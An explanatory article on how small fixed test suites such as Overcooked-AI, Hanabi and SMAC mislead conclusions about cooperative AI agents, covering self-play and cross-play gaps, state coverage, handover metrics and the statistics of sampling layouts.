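# How small fixed test suites mislead conclusions about cooperative and social AI

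## The benchmarks and the claims made from them

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds agents to work with people or with agents from another team. An agent is a program that chooses actions in some environment. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a game millions of times and shifts towards the choices that earned more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for picking an action in every situation.

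Researchers test cooperative and social AI agents in games because a game gives a score and a person can take the place of one of the players. They typically pair an agent with a few partners on a few game levels, report an average score and draw a wider conclusion from it, such as that the agent coordinates well with people or with partners it has never met. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which levels and partners went into the average. Much of the evidence comes from three suites: Overcooked-AI, Hanabi and Melting Pot.

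### How the games work

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They carry three onions to a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Games in the original experiments last 400 steps, so a score of 200 means the team delivered ten soups in that time.

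A layout is one fixed arrangement of such a kitchen. The original suite has five:

- Cramped Room is a tight shared space with one pot, where the cooks easily bump into each other. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds that players can score high there without much coordination.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives one cook the shorter path from the onions to the pot and the other the shorter path from the pot to the serving area, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains. The team does best when each cook takes the work that suits its side.
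- Coordination Ring has a single loop of free squares, and the cooks have to settle on a direction of travel.
- Forced Coordination puts the cooks in positions where neither can serve a dish alone, so they need a joint plan.
- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long table. The good strategy, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across the table instead of carrying them round it.

The software doesn't limit tests to these five kitchens. The PyPI description of *Overcooked-AI* presents them as only some of the available layouts and says that new ones are easy to write by hand or generate with a program.

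Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, spends one on each hint, and recovers one by discarding a card or finishing a stack. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. (Much of the earlier research counted the cards played before the third mistake, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

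Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore also consider why a partner chose a particular hint. If a partner gives a hint about a single red card when other hints were available, that card is probably playable now.

Melting Pot, from Google DeepMind, is a suite of multiplayer games in which the tested agents play alongside a background population of unfamiliar players. The players' interests partly conflict in many of the games, so the tests also help show whether agents choose to cooperate.

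### Partners from the same training run and from elsewhere

A stranger might work out the reading of the red card because it is sensible. Other signals are pure convention, an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner shares it. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned, while training together, to hint "red" or "yellow" to show that the partner's newest card was playable, a signal no person would understand straight away.

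Conventions of this sort arise easily in self-play, where an agent trains or takes its test with copies of itself. Cross-play exposes them. In a cross-play test, researchers train several agents with the same method from different seeds, the random starting points of training, and then pair agents that never met. Let S(agent, partner, layout) stand for the expected score when an agent plays with a given partner on a given layout. For *n* agents from *n* seeds, on one layout, the two averages that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out come to:

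$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S(i, i, \text{layout})$$

$$\text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S(i, j, \text{layout})$$

The self-play gap is the agents' score with partners from their own training run minus their score with partners from other runs. A large gap means the agents depend on something they picked up in their own run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A self-play agent settles on one lever and earns 1 point with its copy. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in ten, so the average cross-play score is 0.1 and the gap between self-play and cross-play is 0.9. If matching on one of the levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, a player who expects a stranger should choose that lever,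 because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play training does not lead to this choice, because an agent and its copy earn more by matching on any of the other nine.

The same failure occurs in the full game of Hanabi. Bard and colleagues trained one type of agent for 20 billion steps, and it averaged 22.73 points out of 25 in two-player self-play. But teams of agents from independent training runs scored only slightly more than zero.

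Hu and colleagues named the underlying problem zero-shot coordination. In the strict sense, several designers agree on a learning method, build their agents separately, and then pair them without practice. Wolski and colleagues point out that a faithful test would need several independent implementations of the method, whereas nearly all published tests use one implementation with different random seeds. Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of cooperating without preparation with any partner, including people, and researchers studying it usually let the agent learn about its teammates during play. Many papers also use "zero-shot coordination" for first meetings with people, so readers have to check which kind of partner each paper covers.

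Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, defend cross-play as a convenient stand-in for both problems, arguing that if agents trained by one method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people. But success in cross-play does not show that agents can work with people, because it tests them only with partners trained by the same method.

Partners or layouts are held-out if the agent's designers did not use them to train the agent or to make design choices before the final test. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommend a held-out pool of teammates with diverse strategies, and at least 1,000 games with each held-out team.

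### What an average score covers

A published score is an average of S over the set *T* of partner and layout pairs that the researchers tried:

$$\text{published score} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(\text{partner},\,\text{layout}) \in T} S(\text{agent}, \text{partner}, \text{layout})$$

The claim in the abstract usually concerns a much larger set than *T*, such as people in general or kitchens in general. The average over *T* estimates the average over that larger set only if *T* is roughly a random sample from it. The five Overcooked layouts are not, since Carroll and colleagues designed most of them to pose particular difficulties. Playing more games per pair does not solve this, because it narrows the error bar on each term in the sum without adding new terms.

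*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* reports that its agent, Albatross, outperformed an earlier method called PECAN by 37.6% on average. Albatross was paired with a program trained to imitate human play on the original five kitchen layouts, and it beat every baseline on four of them. Further tests paired it with scripted partners on three of the same five layouts. The 37.6% average is a fair summary of the pairings it was calculated from, but it gives no information about how Albatross would perform on a sixth layout.

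An average can also hide failures with particular partners in *T*. An agent that scores 200 with one partner and 0 with another has the same mean as an agent that scores 100 with both. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering and wrote separate tests for unusual partner behaviour and unusual situations in Overcooked. These tests revealed effects of training changes that the average reward generally did not.

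It helps to sort every tested pair by whether the agent trained with that partner and whether it trained on that layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) arranges some of its results this way. Each cell below gives the claim that a good score there supports.

| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | The agent has learned the task with these partners. | The agent's skill carries over to other layouts, provided the partner behaves as in training. |
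| **New partner** | The agent coordinates with partners of the tested kind on the layouts where it trained. | The agent coordinates with partners of the tested kind on layouts of the tested kind. |

Self-play scores on the training layouts show how well an agent works with a copy of itself in a familiar setting (top left cell). Cross-play on those layouts and most trials with people test the agent with new partners in the same setting (bottom left). A household robot will meet strangers in kitchens its makers never saw, so a claim about one needs evidence from tests with both new partners and new layouts (bottom right).

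An agent that succeeds with new partners on a familiar layout, and with familiar partners on a new layout, may still fail with new partners on a new layout, because the new layout may call for conventions that never came up on the old one. An agent trained from another seed and a seventy-year-old who has never used a game controller are both new partners, but a good score with the first is little evidence of success with the second. The table therefore limits its claims to partners "of the tested kind".

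### The first Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to test a worry about self-play. Self-play had produced very strong agents for competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In a game with a shared score, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and it hurts more if the agent was counting on perfect play. In their worked example, an agent chooses a branch that would score 8 with an ideal partner, but the partner errs and the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

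The data on human play came from pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Discarding incomplete and very weak games left between 12 and 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. The games were split into two halves, and a model was trained on each half to copy the recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. One model served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy, the program that stands in for a person in the test.

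The main comparison had three kinds of agent, trained separately for each layout. One trained in self-play, and another used population-based training in a pool of three agents that learned alongside each other. The third trained with the first human model, after starting in self-play on most layouts. The researchers ran five seeds and averaged over 100 games of 400 steps.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with themselves. Their scores fell steeply when they were paired with the human proxy, and they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy. Human error explains only part of the drop, since an agent trained directly with the proxy scored well above the self-play agents in the same role. The paper shows the scores for each layout as bar charts, without printed values.

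The proxy was a favourable partner for the agent that trained with a human model. Both models came from the same pool of players, so the proxy was not strictly held-out. The researchers also hand-picked one of each from five candidates so that the proxy would score slightly higher than the training partner. The proxy's quality also varied, and the cloned models played clearly worse than an average person on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

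The trial with real people is therefore more informative. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers each played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a human model beat both others on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them on the other two. Across layouts, agent type made a significant difference (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agent outscored both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

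This pattern matches the simulation but is weaker, as Carroll and colleagues note. They suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits during the game and worked around them, which the proxy could not do.

Two details of the analysis weaken it further. The researchers removed 41 games, some of which were broken and many of which had players who made no effort to cooperate and seemed to be probing the agent for weaknesses. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remains. (For the overall test on the fuller data, the paper reports p < .01, but its F value of 4.10 corresponds to about .02.) The test also treated the games, rather than the 60 people, as independent observations, as its 224 degrees of freedom show. Games by the same person tend to resemble each other, so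 the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

The experiment supports its main point, that a high self-play score is poor evidence of coordination with anyone else, but it gives weaker support to the idea that the solution is a model of people. Carroll and colleagues noted that the agent may instead have benefited from the more varied situations that a clumsy, somewhat random partner led it into during training. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts as one way to test it.

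### Three ways of fitting a fixed suite

The most direct way to fit an agent to a test suite is to train it on that suite. Carroll and colleagues saw the effects in their own kitchen layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would stand waiting for a soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on traffic going one way round for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem as overfitting to the training partners, and later methods have mostly tried to fix it by varying those partners while keeping the same layout. According to *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024), a large body of earlier work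 trained and evaluated its agents on the same level only.

Designers also fit their agents to the suite when they choose settings based on its scores. The self-play agents of 2019 used one learning rate for Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, a lower one for Coordination Ring, and another for the last two layouts. After the trial with people, Carroll and colleagues improved the settings and updated the simulation results without repeating the trial, so the published simulation results and human scores describe slightly different agents. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports searching over training settings across the same five layouts, then selecting the best saved version of each agent.

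Using benchmark scores to select an agent is neither unusual nor improper, but it makes those scores biased estimates of how good the agent is. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good settings whose measured scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The best score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations of that noise above the true value. Retesting the selected agent on the same layouts removes this excess, but the chosen settings may still suit these five kitchens better than others.

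The research field fits its methods to the suite by keeping those that score well on it. Researchers compare a new method with earlier ones on the familiar layouts and publish it if it scores higher, and it then becomes the next baseline. Over many papers, this works like a designer's search over settings, except that the search is spread across teams and no single paper can report how many attempts failed. Gessler and colleagues warn of such overfitting in Hanabi, which most research into zero-shot coordination has relied on. For Overcooked, the argument rests on an analogy with tuning, and the size of the effect is unknown.

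Zhang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked. They say that almost all of these vary only the partners, and that just a handful train agents across different kitchens. They do not explain how they counted, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. Even so, by their account nearly all of this literature falls in the left-hand column of the grid.

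Trials with people have often covered fewer kitchens than the first trial did. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that its agent surpassed human-level performance (p = .045). That result is for Coordination Ring and comes from a study with 25 people. The human study in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used Counter Circuit and a modified version of it. Zhang and colleagues tested their method, which varies partners and kitchens together, with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They had kept both layouts out of their agent's training, but designers in the field had known them for seven years.

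## Checking that the game requires coordination

An agent can score well with its own copies and badly with strangers because its conventions clash with theirs. It can also do so because strangers lead it into situations that never came up in its training, and it doesn't know what to do there. The first problem calls for a way to avoid or negotiate clashing conventions, and the second calls for more varied training. Before blaming a low score on poor coordination, a tester has to check that the game requires coordination.

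### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues separate the two problems with a small guessing game. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of *N* buttons. Bob cannot see the pet. He sees a row of 2*N* light bulbs, one of which lights up, and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. If Alice presses button *a*, counting from 0, the bulb that lights up is

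$$\text{bulb} = 2a + \text{pet}, \qquad \text{pet} = 0 \text{ for a cat, } 1 \text{ for a dog}$$

An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice chose. Bob can therefore guess correctly every time without any agreement about buttons.

Ten pairs of agents learned the game in self-play. Each pair played well, but the agents failed when the researchers mixed the pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned only what their bulbs meant. A Bob who had seen only bulbs 4 and 5 could not interpret bulb 14. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb and scored perfectly with all ten of the original Alices.

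Practicing with random partners would not help in Hu and colleagues' lever game, because an agent can see a partner pull every lever and still not know which one a stranger will pick. The lever players lack a shared convention, whereas the Bobs have met too few of the situations a partner can create, a problem called poor state coverage. Both games produce a large self-play gap, so the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

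### Training on the situations that strangers create

To find the cause in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and ten more with a procedure they call state augmentation:

1. Pair the agents with each other in every combination and let them play some games.
2. Save every tenth state of those games, such as where the cooks stand and what is in the pots, in one shared buffer.
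3. Train each agent in self-play, but start every episode from a random state in the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and repeat, for ten rounds in total.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps. Agents in the second group continued from positions that other agents had reached, but always trained with a copy of themselves. If they then did better with unfamiliar partners, practice with other agents could not be the reason.

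| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play (augmented) | Cross-play (augmented) | Gap (augmented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

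(The published gaps come from unrounded scores, hence the 8 for Forced Coordination.)

Two layouts had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play even before augmentation. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these layouts have few high-scoring strategies, so agents from separate runs end up playing alike. In the other three, the cross-play averages combined very different results. Some pairs of agents from separate runs did as well as an agent paired with its copy, while others delivered almost nothing. Augmentation removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, and no pairing failed completely any more.

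The gap also depends on how researchers build and train the agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ordinary self-play agents on the same layouts and found gaps of 66 in Cramped Room, 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 126 in Counter Circuit. Their Forced Coordination agents scored 200 in self-play, almost exactly as in the table above, but only 10 with strangers, compared with 138 in the table. Testers therefore have to measure the gap with the agents they are using rather than take it from the literature.

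### Is Overcooked unsuitable?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The Forced Coordination result supports their argument well. The results for the other two layouts are less clear, since gaps of 71 and 44 remain.

Part of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play comes from better self-play. In Coordination Ring, augmentation helped some agents find strategies that score around 300 points, which raised the average self-play score from 214 to 269. Augmented agents' cross-play scores are only 16 points below the old self-play average in Coordination Ring and 23 points below it in Counter Circuit. Still, the Coordination Ring agents that average 269 with copies of themselves average 198 with each other. They may disagree about which way to go round the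 ring, or they may still be meeting situations that the buffer missed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The buffer also gives the augmented agents an advantage that they would not have with outsiders. It holds states from games between the same ten agents that are later tested in cross-play, so each agent has practised in situations that its test partners often create. This is acceptable for diagnosing the cause of a gap, but the augmented scores overestimate how well the agents would play with other partners. The shared starting points might also have led all ten agents to form similar habits. A stricter test would fill the buffer with games by one set of agents and use partners from another.

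A larger objection is that a failure can matter whatever its cause. Gessler and colleagues have a fair point about zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, which depends on compatible conventions. But people leave plates in odd places, hesitate and change their minds, so they constantly take an agent into unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues saw this when they played with the agents in the online demonstration by Carroll and colleagues. In the Cramped Room layout, once a person had put plates on several counters, the agents made no real progress. They stood in corners, or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again. Gessler and colleagues had measured a self-play gap of only 2 in the same layout. The agents in the demonstration came from a different training set-up, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a tiny gap in cross-play does not guarantee success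 with people.

In an appendix, Gessler and colleagues accept that Overcooked has been a challenging benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, because its partners vary more in skill and strategy than agents produced by one method. A good Overcooked score with new partners therefore still shows that an agent copes with what those partners do, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could settle on a convention with them.

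Results from Kang and colleagues add some evidence that coverage also matters with people. They train partners that lose points for coming near certain randomly chosen states. These partners learn detours, and the main agent learns to work with them. The main agent scored 316 in cross-play on Coordination Ring, while ordinary self-play agents scored 41. In a trial with 40 people, it scored higher than the six other methods on all five layouts. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment and ran earlier methods from the official code, which may have widened their method's lead. Their method also varies both partners and situations, so the results do not isolate the effect of coverage.

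### When a fixed list of moves is enough

A game can also be too predictable to require coordination. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, explain why. Suppose a game always starts in the same state and its rules involve no chance, so that the current state and the players' actions fully determine the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The team knows the opening state, so it can work out its best joint action there. That action determines the second state, so the team can work out its best action there too, and so on to the end. The team can therefore list all its moves in advance. Each agent needs to know only the time step and which team member it is, and it can ignore everything its partners do.

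Ellis and colleagues tested how far this applied to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark in which agents control individual soldiers in small battles. They trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. These blind agents did worse than normal ones overall, but won just as often in several scenarios. They failed to learn a good policy in only four of the 14 scenarios. The researchers then built SMACv2, which randomizes the soldiers' types and starting positions for each battle. The blind agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps.

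The original Overcooked kitchens also have fixed starting squares and no randomness in their rules, so each has a fixed sequence of moves that earns the best possible score. This does not prove that trained agents, which do see the kitchen, ignore it. But an agent whose partner is a copy following the same plan has little reason to learn what to do when a partner departs from it, which fits the poor state coverage that Gessler and colleagues found. A tester can repeat the blind-agent experiment on any new layout. If agents that see only the clock score as well in self-play as normal agents, a high self-play score on that layout is not evidence that agents respond to each other.

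Ellis and colleagues argue that agents depend on each other's knowledge only when one agent sees something that affects another's best choice and the second agent cannot work it out from its own view. Randomness alone does not guarantee this. In the original kitchens, both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to add what the original lacks. Each cook sees only the squares within a set distance (two squares in their experiments). The kitchens stock several ingredients, and the game draws the recipe at random. A sign shows the recipe, but only a nearby cook can see it. The cooks start in random positions. A correct dish still earns 20 points, but a wrong one now loses 20. Without that penalty, the cook at the stove could ignore its partner and deliver the two possible dishes in turn.

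The new layouts come in three classes, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- In Grounded Coordination, only one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare the dish. The informed cook can pay a small cost to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner. Agents in self-play learn to avoid the cost with a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
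- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button. The game tells the cooks when a delivery was correct, so two strangers could try out signals and keep the ones that work.
- In Demo Cook, the cooks get neither a button nor feedback. The uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods: ordinary self-play, state augmentation, Other-Play and fictitious co-play. Other-Play randomly swaps the ingredient labels each agent sees in training, so that no code can depend on them. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of partners, here eight self-play agents at three stages of training. The table gives the average cross-play scores.

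| Layout | Self-play training | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

The self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 when paired with copies of themselves. They scored below zero on four of the six layouts when paired with unfamiliar partners, which means they delivered more wrong dishes than right ones. Augmentation left large gaps on almost every layout, so wider experience does not solve these layouts, although it nearly solved Forced Coordination.

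Fictitious co-play has the best cross-play score on four layouts, and some of its self-play gaps are small. On Test Time Simple the gap is only 25. But these agents score just 35 there with their own copies, so the gap is small mainly because they play badly with everyone. A report that gives only the gap would make them look like good coordinators. (Gessler and colleagues think that a larger pool of partners might help.)

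Of the new layouts, Demo Cook Simple looks most like the original kitchens. Augmentation raised cross-play there from 36 to 112 and cut the gap from 138 to 54, a larger share than it removed in Coordination Ring. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, got a similar improvement by changing only the agents' input format. Gessler and colleagues had shown each agent its surroundings as a patch on a map of the whole kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues cropped the view and centred it on the agent, which raised Other-Play's cross-play score from 47 to 117. They explain that agents with the original view develop extra conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen. In their set-up, ordinary self-play agents reached 104, and their own method, which also shows each agent where its partner's attention is, reached 132. A large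 part of the original gap on this layout therefore came from the input format, so anyone who cites the gap as a measure of coordination needs to know which format the agents had.

An independent audit partly supports the redesign. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained standard agents on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks and analysed their behaviour. They tested whether one agent's past helps to predict the other's next action, beyond what the other agent's own past already predicts. It did in two of the five original Overcooked layouts and in all 11 OvercookedV2 layouts. Low readings are partly to be expected in the original layouts, because each agent sees everything and so its own past already includes its partner's moves. The result confirms that OvercookedV2 hides information that matters to the agents.

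The count for a related measure, which also takes into account what each agent sees when it chooses, rose from one of five layouts to nine of 11. The measure should in principle be zero for any agent that acts only on its own observations, so those results may partly reflect estimation error.

Memory gave no reliable advantage in any of the 16 layouts, even though a cook in OvercookedV2 may have to remember a recipe that is out of view. It gave none in Hanabi either, where remembering hints is clearly useful. Tessera and colleagues attribute the Hanabi result to their agents, which did not learn to use memory well. The measures depend on what the tested agents learned to do, so stronger agents might produce different results in the same game.

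### Counting how often partners help each other

Even when a game rewards teamwork, a team can score well with little of it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that require cooperation from tasks where it is optional. Forced Coordination requires it, because one cook has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving area. In Counter Circuit, a single cook can make and serve soup while the other stands idle. A person may also work harder to make up for a passive agent, and the shared score doesn't show this.

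Their measure counts how often one player's action makes a later action by the other player possible. It describes each action *a* by its preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before a player can take it, and by the facts it makes true, add(*a*). An action by player *j* and a later action by player *i* are interdependent if

$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i), \qquad i \neq j$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which lets the other cook pick it up. This handover counts as constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must contribute to the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup. It must also not travel in a loop, meaning that the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver did not have it before.

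Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to four published methods, all of which train an agent with a pool of varied partners. They recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot. The table shows average scores and constructive handovers per game when the agents played with people.

| Method | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: handovers | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: handovers |
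|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 |

Score and handovers were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). The strong correlation mostly follows from the kitchen's layout. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so 20 points take four handovers, or one for every five points. The averages in the table match that rate almost exactly. The result therefore shows that the measure counts handovers correctly, but it adds no information about teamwork beyond what the score gives.

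On the Counter Circuit layout, teams with COLE, the highest-scoring agent there, delivered nearly four soups per game but made only about one constructive handover for every two soups. In self-play on this layout, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 handovers and HSP made 1.8. Anyone comparing them by score would have judged them equally cooperative.

One test shows that the agents often fail to respond when a partner offers help. Biswas and colleagues paired them in Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for them. COLE and MEP made fewer than one constructive handover per game, while a fully cooperative partner would have made four to seven. HSP and FCP made none and scored zero points. When the agents played Counter Circuit with people, they left unused 70% to 98% of the objects their partners made available. These percentages probably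 overstate how much help the agents refused, because the measure counts any onion on the counter as an offer, and people also put things down for their own convenience. In Forced Coordination, where the team cannot score without handovers, the agents still left 37% to 41% of the objects unused.

A low handover count does not always mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who each fill their own pot and stay out of each other's way are dividing the work sensibly, but their count is zero. More handovers do not always bring more points either. With a human proxy in Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160 with 4.5 handovers and COLE scored 100 with 7.5. *Coordination Matters* (2026) suggests looking together at how much agents get in each other's way, whether they complete joint tasks, how they divide the work, and how much effort they waste. Handovers fall mainly under joint tasks, so a tester who counts them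 should also record collisions and each player's share of the work.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added constructive handovers to the training reward. The agents made more of them, but their task scores stayed about the same. The handover count is not independent evidence of cooperation for agents trained to increase it, so a tester would need a measure that was not part of their training.

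## Testing on layouts the agent has never seen

Using standard training, Gessler and colleagues measured self-play gaps of 2, 0, 118, 61 and 104 points on the five original Overcooked kitchens. The mean is 57. If we treat these five kitchens as a sample, we can calculate how far that mean might be from the average gap for Overcooked kitchens in general.

### What five layouts can establish

The five gaps have a standard deviation of about 55, so the usual 95% interval for the mean is

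$$57 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{55.3}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 57 \pm 69$$

The average gap over all kitchens could therefore be anywhere from −12 to 126. At the lower end, agents would do slightly better with strangers than with their own copies. The upper end exceeds all five measured gaps. If the spread stayed the same, just over 30 layouts would narrow the interval to 20 points either side of the average, and 100 layouts would narrow it to about 11.

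The result also depends heavily on which layouts a team picks. The mean gap would be 1 in a paper that used only Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, but 111 in one that used only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two layouts Zhang and colleagues used in their trial with people.

Estimates of improvement are just as uncertain. State augmentation, which starts training games from situations other agents had reached, cut the gap by an average of 31 points across the five layouts (95% interval −6 to 69). It clearly helped on three of them, but five layouts are too few to show that it would help on layouts in general.

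Even these intervals are generous, because the formula assumes a random sample, and the five hand-picked kitchens are not one.

More games or more training seeds do not solve the problem. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of an experiment on agents' memory, separates three sources of variation in scores on automatically generated maps: the training seeds, the maps and the chance events of each game. Each has its own remedy. Suppose *S* agents each play *G* games on every one of *L* layouts. The standard model for such a design gives

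$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layout}}}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layout} \times \text{seed}}}{LS} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{game}}}{LSG}$$

where the third term covers agents that happen to suit particular layouts. Only a larger *L* reduces the first term. With five layouts and a spread of 55 points between them, that term alone leaves a standard error of about 25, even with a thousand seeds.

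### Picking levels from a longer list

Some benchmarks offer many more levels than a typical paper uses, so researchers can choose among them. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2022. Many used a single environment and typically reported only a few of its levels. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

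To show the danger, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the published data from the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which covered four training methods on 14 maps. On all 14, QMIX beat the older VDN. The researchers then kept only six maps: two easy, two medium and two hard. This selection looks balanced, and papers often use six maps. On those six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

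There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps out of 14, so a team that chooses after seeing its results has many chances to find a favourable set. The reanalysis shows that the choice of maps can change the conclusion even when the scores stay the same, though it doesn't show that any team picked its maps this way.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers set a compulsory list of levels. This prevents selective reporting, but researchers can then all overfit to the same levels. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates on most of the 14 popular maps were at or near 100%. They therefore also want more benchmarks that test agents on unseen levels.

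Their recommended error bars should also be interpreted carefully, because they don't show how much the result might change with new levels. The error bars come from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the training runs within each level and recalculates the average. The list of levels stays the same, so the interval shows only how much the result might change with new training runs on those levels.

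### Training on many generated levels

Procedural generation produces layouts automatically from rules, so large samples take little effort to make. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) used it in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* to find out how many training levels an agent needs. They generated training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels for four games, including a version of Overcooked with tomato soup. They also generated 100 held-out levels for each game. For almost every game and set size, they did ten separate training runs.

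They then compared each agent's score on its training levels with its score on the held-out ones. The difference is the generalization gap (unlike the self-play gap, it compares levels rather than partners). In all four games, the generalization gap shrank substantially as the training set grew, starting with the increase from one level to ten, and was close to zero at about 1,000 levels.

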